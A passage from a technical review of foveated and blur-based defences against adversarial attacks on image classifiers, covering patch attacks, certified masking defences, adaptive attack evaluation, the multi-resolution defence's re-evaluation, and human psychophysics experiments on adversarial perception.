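| Five waves (period 10 pixels) | 21 steps | 0 |
| Fine texture (period 4 pixels) | 0.002 steps | 0 |

At σ = 3 the attacker loses the fine texture but can still draw recognisable shapes. At σ = 11 little more than a few soft blobs of colour remains. This much blur should defeat a patch made for an undefended network, but the blobs can still differ from their surroundings by dozens of steps, far more than the usual budget for a faint perturbation. Whether they can change the label depends on how much the network relies on coarse colour in the background. Training on foveated images may increase this reliance, because the network receives little else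 from the background.

The best available evidence comes from a test of uniform blur. Saha and colleagues passed the attacked images through a Gaussian filter 7 pixels wide, which raised mAP from 56.2 to 71.5. They then optimised a new patch with the filter switched on at randomly chosen steps, and mAP fell to 53.3, slightly lower than with no blur. But the filter was much narrower than the peripheral blur in R-Blur, and it blurred the objects too, so a stronger blur that spared the objects might have worked better against the new patch.

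No published test appears to optimise a background-only attack through a foveated model. Mukherjee and colleagues use an adversarial sticker to illustrate how GFNet and FALcon might avoid a local attack, but their experiments measure transfer attacks on the whole image. Testing a background-only attack would need fairly few resources. A researcher could hold R-Blur's fixation point on the object, optimise a patch in the corner through the blur, and enlarge it until the label changed. Repeating the attack with a movable fixation point would show how much easier it gets when the patch can also draw the fixation point towards itself.

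### Defences that come with a guarantee

Some patch defences can guarantee that an attack will fail. Their usual measure is certified accuracy, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines as the share of test images that keep the right label under every patch the threat model allows. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, even when the attacker knows the defence. These threat models usually let the patch cover the object too, so they are harder to defend against than the background-only attacks in this section.

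The proofs rely on limiting how much of the image each prediction uses. Derandomised smoothing classifies many small pieces of the image separately and counts their votes. For example, a 224-pixel image has 224 vertical strips 19 pixels wide, if strips may wrap around the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 50 of them. The attacker can therefore take at most 50 votes from the right label and give them to another, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, so that a patch can corrupt only a few local features, and masks the features that look suspicious. Both methods lose a lot of clean accuracy because a small piece of an image is often hard to recognise.

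*PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any classifier, because it covers small areas and leaves the rest of the image visible. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, apply it to images of 32 × 32 pixels and patches of 5 × 5. They use 36 square masks, each 9 pixels wide, on a grid with steps of 5 pixels. A mask has to be at least as wide as the patch plus the step minus one, here 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so that one of the masks covers the patch completely wherever it lies. The model then classifies an image as follows:

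1. It applies each mask in turn and records 36 predictions. If they all agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the label stays the same every time, the model returns it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, the model returns the majority label.

To certify an image, the defender tries each of the 36 masks and all 630 pairs of masks on the clean version. If all 666 predictions are correct, no patch of that size can change the answer.

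The proof starts from the fact that one of the masks covers whatever patch the attacker adds. The image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the model's prediction on it is correct and stays correct when the model adds any second mask. If all 36 predictions agree in the first step, they must therefore agree on the right label. If they disagree, no wrong minority label can pass the second step, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it passes the second step, because the prediction under the mask that covers the patch stays correct with every second mask. If the right label is in the majority, the model returns it in the third step.

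The table gives ImageNet results reported in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) for a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The same transformer scored 84.8 per cent on clean images without a defence, so adding the guarantee lowered accuracy by less than one point. The main drawback is the extra computation, since each image needs at least 36 predictions and sometimes hundreds.

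Lyu and colleagues report 75.5 per cent for their own method, CertMask, which needs only one round of masking, but its guarantee seems to have a gap. CertMask arranges the masks so that exactly six cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns the label with exactly six votes, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give the right label, and so does a seventh that hides only part of it. The right label then has seven votes, and the rule returns the majority label, which is wrong. Their theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, which doesn't rule out this failure, so 62.1 per cent is the safer figure.

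Masking fails when it hides the feature that identifies the object. With an ordinary ResNet-50, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8 per cent of traffic signs, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the number. Training on images with pairs of masks applied raised the certified share to 60.0 per cent. Foveation has an advantage over masking because it keeps the object visible as long as the fixation point is right.

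A certificate for a clean test image also guarantees little about an image received in use, which may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the usual double-masking check can never certify an image whose patch has changed the undefended model's answer. Their method tries combinations of up to four masks and can certify some of these images. On ImageNet it reached 35.1 per cent with patches 16 pixels wide.

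Blur alone offers no such guarantee, because some of the patch remains in every view, whereas a crop at a preset position entirely removes a patch outside it. Adding randomised smoothing to the blur would hardly help. Shah and Raj's certificates have a radius of about 1, but a solid patch 50 pixels wide that differs from its surroundings by half the brightness range in all three colours has an ℓ2 length of about 43. A blur of σ = 11 reduces this only to about 33.

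### Moving the camera

A saccade within a photograph changes how the model samples the patch, but not where the patch sits relative to the object. Moving a camera can change both. Wu and colleagues built a system with a perception network, which combines each new view with stored information from earlier ones, and a policy network, which controls how the camera turns next. The system takes up to four views. They trained it on patches of random noise, so it did not learn to recognise one particular attack.

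Most of the tests put the patch on the object. In the face recognition tests, the attacker uses a patch covering 8 per cent of the image to make the system mistake one person for another. When the patch was designed to work from several angles, 77 per cent of attacks succeeded against a system that moved the camera at random and combined the views. The full system reduced this to 7 per cent. An adaptive attack, optimised over many possible camera movements, succeeded in 8 per cent of attempts to impersonate someone and 22 per cent of attempts to avoid recognition. Against the undefended system, both rates were 100 per cent.

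Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained the policy with reinforcement learning instead, so that it could plan over more steps. They tested it on scanned 3D objects with a patch covering a fifth of the object's bounding box. An adaptive attack succeeded 29 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent against the best rival defence and 100 per cent with no defence.

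The moving camera helped less in the billboard scenes, which are the closest match to a background attack. The 2024 system raised mAP from between 30.6 and 34.2 to about 39.4 under all three attacks, recovering roughly half of what was lost to the patches. A much simpler defence, which smooths noisy-looking regions in a single picture, reached 36.4 to 37.8. Wu and colleagues report no adaptive attack for these scenes, so a billboard designed to counter the moving camera might do more damage.

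## Attacks on the attended region and on all fixations at once

A foveated model keeps the attended region sharp, so an attacker who knows where the model will fixate can ignore the background and perturb the object, even with fine texture.

The attended region also tends to hold much of the evidence for the label. Elsayed and colleagues blacked out the patches Saccader chose and gave the rest of each image to an ordinary ResNet. Accuracy fell further than when they blacked out patches chosen by other methods. FoveaTer, however, depended more on its pooled periphery than on its sharp centre.

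### A floor under the attacker's gain

Peripheral blur, however strong, does not protect R-Blur's 48-pixel window, which covers only 4.6 per cent of the image. The table is for a hypothetical network that is equally sensitive everywhere and whose gradient varies independently from pixel to pixel. The attacker has a per-pixel budget and accounts for the blur. The attacker's first-order gain is scaled to 100 without any blur, and the other values are calculated from the earlier figures for what survives each blur.

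| Treatment of the periphery | Gain from the periphery | Gain from the sharp window | Window's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 4.6 | 5% |
| Blur, σ = 3 pixels | 9.0 | 4.6 | 34% |
| Blur, σ = 10.9 pixels | 2.5 | 4.6 | 65% |
| Deletion | 0 | 4.6 | 100% |

As the blur gets stronger, a larger share of the attacker's gain comes from the window. Real networks are probably more sensitive to changes on the object than around it, which raises the minimum gain an attacker keeps however strong the blur is. If the network is ten times as sensitive inside the window as outside it, the attacker keeps about a third of the original gain even when the model deletes everything else.

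Few experiments directly test attacks on the attended region. In the clearest, Luo and colleagues attacked the object crop, and AlexNet's accuracy fell below 2 per cent. No published test appears to confine the whole perturbation budget to the sharp window of a model that blurs its periphery.

An ℓ2 attack comes close to an attack on the attended region alone, because the attacker can concentrate the perturbation anywhere. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1 can change each pixel value by about two-thirds of a brightness step if spread over the whole image, 1.4 steps if confined to five separate windows, and 3 steps if confined to one. R-Blur kept 17 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at this budget, but Shah and Raj don't report how much of the perturbation lay in the windows. Perturbations seem to gather on the object in the example pictures from Akkaya and colleagues, which is weak evidence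 that attacks do concentrate on the attended region.

### When several fixations help

Each added fixation exposes more of the image. Five sharp windows that don't overlap cover 23 per cent of it, and twelve cover 55 per cent. FoveaTer keeps the sharp features from earlier fixations, so after five fixations it can classify from up to 45 sharp features on a grid of 196, the same 23 per cent. When Jonnalagadda and colleagues removed this memory, accuracy fell by only one point.

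A larger exposed area doesn't necessarily make the attacker stronger. Most of these models average their scores over the views, so a pixel that is sharp in only one of five views has a fifth of the influence it would have in a single-view model. An attacker with a per-pixel budget can perturb all five windows fully, which exactly offsets the averaging. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget has to divide it among the windows, so the attack's effect on the average score is smaller by a factor of √5.

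The rest depends on whether the views call for the same changes. Let hᵢ be the gradient of the loss for fixation i, traced back to the original pixels. To first order, the best joint attack on n views raises the average loss by the left-hand side of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\Big\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h_i\|_1$$

The right-hand side is what the attacker would gain with a separate perturbation for every view. The two sides are equal unless some pixel would have to get brighter for one view and darker for another. This conflict arises where several views use the same pixels, for instance through the blurred periphery, so windows that don't overlap don't cause it by themselves.

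In this invented example, view A sees pixel 1 sharply, view B sees pixel 2 sharply, and both use pixels 3 and 4.

| Pixel | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Attack on A alone | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Brighten | Brighten |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | Leave | Brighten |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Brighten | Brighten |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | Brighten | Darken |

The attack on A alone raises A's loss by 6ε and lowers B's by ε, an average increase of 2.5ε. The joint attack raises A's loss by 4ε and B's by 6ε, an average of 5ε, which is a sixth less than the 6ε that separate perturbations would achieve. Someone who tested only the first attack on B would conclude that changing fixation defeats the perturbation.

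If the gradients for different views were independent at every pixel, the joint attack would keep 1/√n of the gain, or 45 per cent for five views and 29 per cent for twelve. The attacker could make up for the loss with a budget 2.2 or 3.5 times as large, respectively. Gradients for real views should agree more than this, because the views show the same object to the same network. R-Blur's results on Ecoset-10 suggest at most a modest conflict between views, since its accuracy under attack was 34 per cent with one central fixation and 45 per cent with five preset ones.

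*Multi-attacks* (2023) studied a harder version of the problem, in which a single perturbation has to push many images towards different labels. It averaged the outputs of up to ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10, and one perturbation could fool fewer images at once as the number of networks grew. Extra fixations probably have a similar but weaker effect, since the attacker needs only one wrong label for one object.

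FoveaTer's optional early stop could make the attacker's job easier. It ends the search once the top label is unusually probable for its class and the runner-up is unusually improbable. An attacker who makes the model confidently wrong at the first fixation wouldn't need to fool it at later ones. If the first fixation is always at the centre, the attacker can target a known region covering 4.6 per cent of the image, although the blurred surroundings would still influence the answer. Jonnalagadda and colleagues didn't report an attack on this version.

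Averaging is also vulnerable if an attacker is allowed to change one window without limit, as with an adversarial patch, because a single extreme score can outweigh four correct views. Taking the median would prevent this, but it makes the model harder to evaluate, as the multi-resolution defence described below shows.

### The adaptive attack, step by step

An attack on all fixations extends ordinary PGD:

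$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta L\big(F(T_{f_i,r_k}(x+\delta_t)),\,y\big)\Big]\Big)$$

F is the classifier, T the foveation, fᵢ the i-th fixation point and r_k one draw of whatever is random in the model. The attacker repeats these steps:

1. Find the fixation points for the current perturbed image. Preset points stay where they are. A model that predicts its fixation points has to predict them again at every step, because the perturbation may have moved them.
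2. Foveate the image around each point, classify every view, and compute the gradient back through the foveation to the original pixels.
3. Add up the losses over the fixations. If the model averages its scores, the loss of the averaged score is a useful alternative, because a plain sum can reward the attack for pushing an already misclassified view even further.
4. Repeat with K fresh random draws and average the gradients.
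5. If a step has no useful gradient, run the real step when classifying but use a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient.
6. Update the perturbation and limit its total distance from the clean image to ε.

After the last step, the attacker tests the image on the real model with new random draws. For FoveaTer, an attacker could carry out the third step by maximising the training loss, which is already a sum over five fixations.

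The averaging in the fourth step is called expectation over transformation. It searches for one perturbation that works on average over all the transformations, because a perturbation found by attacking a single transformation would work only for that transformation. Elsayed and colleagues point out that Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that perturbations can survive rescaling, rotation and shifts.

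Averaging also matters because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose the random part of that gradient is typically five times as large as the useful part. A single draw then gives the right sign 58 per cent of the time, while an average of 40 draws gives it about 90 per cent of the time. A long run of small steps does some of this averaging, but in a short attack on a randomised model the errors may not average out.

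The calculation takes a lot of computation, which may be why so few evaluations do it. Choi and colleagues used 100 steps, 40 random sets of fixation points and 12 glances, so one image required up to 48,000 foveated views.

The stand-in used in the fifth step has to resemble the real operation. For example, treating R-Blur as absent made the attack on it much weaker.

### Why image transformations mislead attacks

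Foveation is one of a family of defences that transform the image before classifying it, and many of these have suffered from gradient masking. Zoran and colleagues cite a 2017 defence, *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, which used preprocessing steps without usable gradients. These steps stop a plain gradient attack, but an attacker can get round them with a method that needs no gradients. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) presents adaptive attacks on an ensemble that combines several image transformations and concludes that the ensemble "cannot provide expected robustness".

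A foveated model can mask gradients if it chooses discrete fixation points or samples the image at random. A rule that ignores outlying views can also mask gradients, because it hides most of the views from the attack.

### The multi-resolution defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took part of their idea from eye movements. Even when a person looks steadily at something, their eyes make tiny jumps called microsaccades, which move the image across the retina. With larger saccades, the person sees the same object at different levels of sharpness and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that seeing many versions of an object makes human vision more robust.

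Their model makes four copies of each 32-pixel CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise, shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and stacks the copies as 12 colour channels. Like several foveated defences, the model combines blur, randomness and multiple views, but it is not foveated, because it has no fixation point and treats every part of the image alike.

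The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when a perturbation fooled the last layer of a ResNet152, most earlier layers still recognised the original object. They therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. It then subtracts from each label's scores the highest score that any predictor gave that label. Each label's final score is the median across predictors, or the third-highest score when the predictors are layers of one network.

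This stops one overconfident predictor from determining the answer, but it also makes the gradient less informative. Suppose five predictors give a wrong label scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If we ignore the two subtractions, the median is 3, and its gradient depends only on the predictor that gave 3. Raising that score to 10 raises the median only to 4. An attack on the mean would raise all five scores together, and raising each by 2 brings the median to 5.

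The table gives the published accuracy of models trained without adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack was the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With CrossMax over the layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such models combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best adversarially trained model on RobustBench at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

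These results were striking for a model that had never trained on perturbed images, though the CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images and could be off by about 8 points. The CIFAR-100 headline figure of 48.2 per cent also calls for caution, because the detailed results show that only 37.3 per cent of images were still classified correctly after both attacks in the set. The higher figure seems to come from feeding the attacked images back into the model with fresh noise. If so, about a tenth of the images were misclassified during the attack but classified correctly when the noise was redrawn, as one would expect from an attack fitted too closely to particular noise.

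Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients. They had tested its two subtractions separately and in both orders on an ensemble of ten networks. Against perturbations of 4/255, the chosen order gave 22 per cent accuracy and the reverse order gave zero. They took this as support for the design, but so large an effect from swapping the subtractions is also a reason to doubt that the attack was strong enough.

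### The re-evaluation and its error

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, traced the apparent robustness to gradient masking by the randomness and by CrossMax. They also applied a unit test for attacks, which alters a model to guarantee that a successful perturbation exists and checks whether the attack finds one. The attack did so only 60 per cent of the time. Their adaptive attack averaged gradients over the randomness, replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, and then tested the resulting perturbations on the original defence.

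The first version of this attack reduced accuracy almost to zero, partly because of a programming error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's perturbed image and allowed another 8/255 of change, so the total could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their paper.

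| Evaluation at a nominal 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, standard attack | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, standard attack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, adaptive attack with the error | near 0 | near 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort, own adaptive attack on a stronger version | not given | over 20% |

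The correction restored some robustness, but the main criticism still applies, because the standard attack overstated the defence's accuracy by 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. The remaining accuracy is far below that of the adversarially trained models the defence had seemed to match.

Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a quick demonstration version, while his own figure comes from a model using all 54 layers of the network. He calls the figure preliminary and describes the attack only briefly, so the difference between the two results could come from a better model or a weaker attack. The defence appeared as a NeurIPS 2024 workshop poster, and ML Anthology's *Fort, Stanislav* page, which includes entries from 2026, lists no later version.

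Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. In his example, a model classified an attacked image of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain. When he showed both images to a lecture audience with a short list of labels, the audience mostly agreed with the model. Two images and a restricted choice of labels aren't enough to establish how often attacks change what people see. But when an attack does, the original label is no longer a fair standard.

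The recognisable shapes had also been used as evidence for the defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. The corrected results contradict at least the strong form of that idea. Zhang and colleagues list Luo and colleagues' multiple viewpoints among earlier ideas that hadn't worked.

### Checks for a foveated defence

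Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for robustness tests in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) highlights three of the checklist's requirements: adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and proof that the attacks have converged. AutoAttack helps with the last two, but its settings are fixed, so it can't adapt to a new kind of fixation policy.

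For a foveated model, a convincing evaluation would include these checks:

- **Movable gaze.** The attack recomputes the fixation points on the perturbed image and can also aim to move them. Neither R-Blur nor SAFER-AiD faced such an attack.
- **Enough averaging.** The evaluator increases the number of random draws until accuracy stops falling, then scores the finished images on new draws.
- **Enough steps.** One adversarially trained model from Zoran and colleagues had 57.5 per cent accuracy after 10 attack steps and 38.7 after 1,000. FoveaTer's published test stopped at 10.
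- **A version without masking.** The evaluator replaces hard choices and medians with soft choices and means, attacks that version, and transfers the perturbations to the real model.
- **Attacks without gradients.** If they beat PGD, masking is likely. If they fail, that is little comfort for a random model, as the SPSA results of Choi and colleagues showed.
- **A very large budget.** Accuracy should fall to zero when the attacker can change the image almost freely. If it doesn't, the attack is broken.
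- **The size of the final perturbation.** The evaluator measures it against the clean image, which would have exposed the error in the 2024 re-evaluation at once.
- **Separate regions.** The same budget goes first into the sharp windows alone, then into the periphery alone, then into the whole image.

An image should count as robust only if every attack on it fails. Akkaya and colleagues instead averaged over attacks, which lets weak attacks raise the score.

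### Combining foveation with adversarial training

Adversarial training could in principle protect the sharp window while blur or cropping weakens the rest of the perturbation. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination on a model with a real fovea. The closest results come from models that process the whole image.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan added light adversarial training to their defence and reported 78.1 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 51.3 per cent on CIFAR-100. These figures come from the same standard attack that had overstated the defence's accuracy without adversarial training, so they may be much too high.

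The sequential attention model of Zoran and colleagues is better supported. Its accuracy fell only from 46.7 to 46.1 per cent when attack steps increased from 250 to 1,000, and plots of its loss were smooth. When any wrong label counted as a success, at a budget of 4/255, it scored 46.8 per cent, compared with 39.7 for an adversarially trained ResNet-152. But a network without sequential attention, trained to respond almost linearly to small changes, scored 47.0, so better training alone achieved as much as adding attention.

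Adversarial training would also be harder for a foveated model. It needs a strong attack at every update, and Elsayed and colleagues warn that choosing fixations by a non-differentiable step may interfere with this. An attack that saves computation by holding the gaze still would teach the network to resist perturbations inside known windows but leave the choice of windows undefended. Preset fixation points avoid that problem, so a practical first experiment would be to compare an adversarially trained R-Blur with five preset points to the same network trained without blur.

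## What human vision shows about foveation and robustness

Foveation became a candidate defence because people have foveas and seem hard to fool. This reasoning assumes that people resist adversarial perturbations and that foveation helps them do so. Experiments on people support the first assumption fairly well, but they provide little direct evidence for the second, mainly because they rarely separate foveation from the many other differences between a person and a neural network.

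### A single glimpse

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations to fool people. They couldn't compute gradients through a person, so they used a transfer attack, targeting ten ImageNet networks at once and hoping that whatever fooled all ten would also fool people. They also placed a model of the retina in front of the networks. It blurred the image more strongly away from the centre, based on measurements from macaques and the viewing distance in the experiment. The model was differentiable, so the attack could account for this blur.

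Thirty-eight people looked at a cross in the middle of a screen. An image appeared there for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that limited further processing of it. The participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough to notice. As a control, the researchers sometimes turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the image.

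In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), the upright perturbation raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). Networks did much worse. The attack fooled two networks that were not used to make the perturbations, one of them adversarially trained, on 57 to 89 per cent of images, depending on the type of picture and test.

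In another test, neither of the two labels offered was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and have to call it a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted label more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image. The bias was significant only in quick answers.

A typical fixation lasts more than 200 milliseconds, so the participants had no time for a saccade. The perturbation still affected their choices even though they had a fovea and a blurred periphery, so peripheral blur during one fixation is not enough to make people immune.

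The blur in this experiment was probably mild, though. The images were 256 pixels wide and spanned 14.2°, or about 18 pixels per degree, so their left and right edges were only about 7° from the cross. The eye could resolve every pixel there by the detection limit of Ashraf and colleagues, but would lose about 60 per cent of the resolution by the stricter gap-in-a-ring values. The perturbation also covered the part of the image that fell on the fovea. Neither study tested the filter idea directly, which would require perturbing only the surroundings of a fixated object, preferably far from the point of gaze.

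### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. In their main experiments, two versions of the same photograph stayed on the screen side by side until the participant picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The perturbations had budgets of 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. The attack averaged over rotations, shifts and changes of size so that the perturbations would still work however people sat at their screens. Each of the three experiments had almost 400 participants. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, except in the second row, which gives a difference between two averages.

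| Task | Viewing time | Budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a label; upright or flipped perturbation | 63–71 ms | 32/255 | 4–9 points more errors |
| The same, cats and dogs only | Unlimited | 32/255 | 4.6 points more errors |
| Choose between images perturbed towards and away from their true class | Unlimited | 2–16/255 | 3–5 points above chance |
| Choose between a perturbation towards a wrong class and its mirror image | Unlimited | 2–16/255 | 5–7 points above chance |
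| Choose between perturbations towards two wrong classes | Unlimited | 2–16/255 | 5–7 points above chance |

Even the smallest perturbations, 2/255 towards two wrong classes, slightly but reliably biased people's choices in a forced comparison. People agreed with the networks 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that the attack had not used. When people were simply asked to label a perturbed image, they made few mistakes, even at 16/255.

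The second row of the table weakens a common reading of the 2018 experiment, that more viewing time protects people from the perturbation. With unlimited time, error rates were 13.5 per cent for the real perturbation and 8.9 per cent for the control, a gap within the range found for brief glimpses. The comparison is loose because the participants and conditions differed. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a perturbation this large may hide parts of the image that people need, which would also explain some of the original effect.

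Saccades don't remove the bias either. With unlimited time, participants could look directly at any part of either picture and see the perturbation there sharply. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected, partly from one picture of a cat, that the retinal layer was important for fooling people, but Veerabadran and colleagues used the same kind of layer and found it "not essential". That result would be strong evidence against peripheral blur if participants had kept their eyes still, but they were free to move them.

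*Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could predict the labels machines gave to a wide range of adversarial images, including patterns resembling television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most such agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and found near-chance agreement after controlling for the choice of images and labels. The last row of the table is partial evidence against this explanation, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named. The perturbations in the table were also far subtler than those adversarial images.

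### Peripheral vision and robust features

Harrington and Deza asked whether adversarially trained networks, which have no fovea, discard the same information as human peripheral vision. For each photograph, they adjusted random noise until a network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to the photograph. The layer ignored any difference that remained between the two images. If people also couldn't tell them apart at some eccentricity, the pair would be metamers there, meaning physically different images that look the same.

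The resulting image looked nothing like the photograph when the network was an ordinary one, but looked like a locally scrambled version of the photograph when the network was adversarially trained. The third kind of image was a texform, made by a texture model of peripheral vision that keeps an image's coarse layout and local texture statistics.

Twelve people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while images 6.7° wide appeared for 100 milliseconds at various distances from it. In one task they picked the odd one out of three peripheral images, and in the other they matched an image at the centre to one of two in the periphery. They could nearly always tell the ordinary network's images from the originals, at any distance from the centre. For the robust network's images, accuracy fell with distance and approached chance slightly above 30°, and it fell in much the same way for texforms.

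Harrington and Deza conclude that adversarially trained networks capture some aspects of peripheral processing. They conjecture that people learn robust features by seeing the same objects directly and in their peripheral vision. In MIT CSAIL's *The benefits of peripheral vision for machines*, Thomas Wallis, a perception researcher who was not involved in the work, calls the proposed link an "intriguing hypothesis".

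The evidence for the link is indirect. Almost any moderate distortion gets harder to see further from the point of gaze, and the experiment had no blurred images for comparison. The ordinary network's images were so unlike the photographs that performance stayed near its ceiling and had little room to decline. Harrington and Deza had also tuned the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust images, which accounts for some of the similarity between them. The participants only compared images and faced no adversarial attack. Gant and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly with a foveated texture module, and their results were mixed.

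### Is human-like blur best for recognition?

A fovea might also help recognition itself. Pramod, Katti and Arun (2018), in *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition*, trained VGG-16 networks on about 500,000 ImageNet photographs blurred around the labelled object. They modelled human blur for a viewing distance of 120 centimetres, then varied how quickly the blur increased with eccentricity. A blur factor of 1 matches the human profile, and larger factors mean stronger peripheral blur.

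| Blur factor | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 65.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 50.7% |
| 1 (human) | 73.0% | 52.1% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 58.9% | 48.0% |

The human profile scored highest, but only 2.1 points above no blur, and only one network was trained for each profile. The weakest blur should be nearly the same as none, yet its network scored a point lower, so differences of about this size may come from chance variation in training. The human-profile network also reached 73.0 per cent on the training images, while no other network exceeded 66, which looks more like an unusually successful training run than the peak of a smooth trend. Pramod and colleagues found that the gain was significant across the 1,000 categories, but that doesn't show that a second set of networks would give the same ranking.

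Hand-drawn boxes also fixed the centre of the blur on the object in both training and testing, an advantage that an eye doesn't have. Pramod and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, since stronger blur would then have helped more. But very strong blur also degrades the outer parts of a large object, so the benefit could peak at an intermediate level of blur.

In tests, people spotted animals with 94.9 per cent accuracy in sharp images, 94.5 per cent with human-like blur and about 93 per cent with blur four times as steep. People evidently don't need the detail that human-like blur removes. None of these experiments included adversarial perturbations, so human-like blur may add nothing to robustness even if it is best for recognition.

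### Noise, feedback and infancy

People's robustness might come from something other than foveation. Neurons respond slightly differently each time they receive the same input, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that similar randomness makes networks more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. Randomness made models of hearing more robust too, and hearing doesn't involve gaze. Training noise was also the most valuable component of R-Blur. But all of this evidence comes from models, and attacks on random models are easy to get wrong.

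Feedback may also help explain human robustness. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, while the networks in the 2018 experiment passed information only forwards. Elsayed and colleagues propose that people with unlimited time use feedback to recover the right answer, but that brief, masked images leave too little time for it. They also suggest that people with unlimited time may instead remain highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using feedforward networks. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which feedback or sideways connections made networks more robust. They list richer training data, a wider range of tasks and knowledge of three-dimensional structure as other possible explanations.

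Extra viewing time allows both feedback and saccades, so comparing short and long exposures can't show which one matters. An experiment with an eye tracker could separate the two. If people did just as well on long exposures when they held their gaze still as when they moved their eyes freely, saccades would not be the explanation.

A third idea is that people learn robust features because infants see poorly. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that changed during training as human vision does from birth to age 25. Early images were blurred, low in colour and stripped of faint patterns. The team removed the faint patterns by splitting each image into waves and deleting any whose power fell below a threshold, which they lowered as the simulated age increased.

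All tests used sharp images. Under the strongest PGD attack, accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a network trained normally. The network had no filter at test time, so the gain must have come from what it had learnt. This supports Shah and Raj's hypothesis that exposure to degraded images makes vision robust, but the effect does not require a fovea.

Lu and colleagues trained further networks on one kind of change at a time and found that deleting faint patterns contributed most to robustness against adversarial perturbations. This makes sense because adversarial perturbations are faint by design but not always fine, so blur can leave some of them in place. Blur and colour changes helped mainly with blurred and compressed images. Deleting faint patterns also raised shape bias more than blur did. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its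 texture is typical of a different object. It was 0.34 for the ordinary network, 0.41 with blur alone, 0.73 with deletion of faint patterns alone and 0.85 with all three changes.

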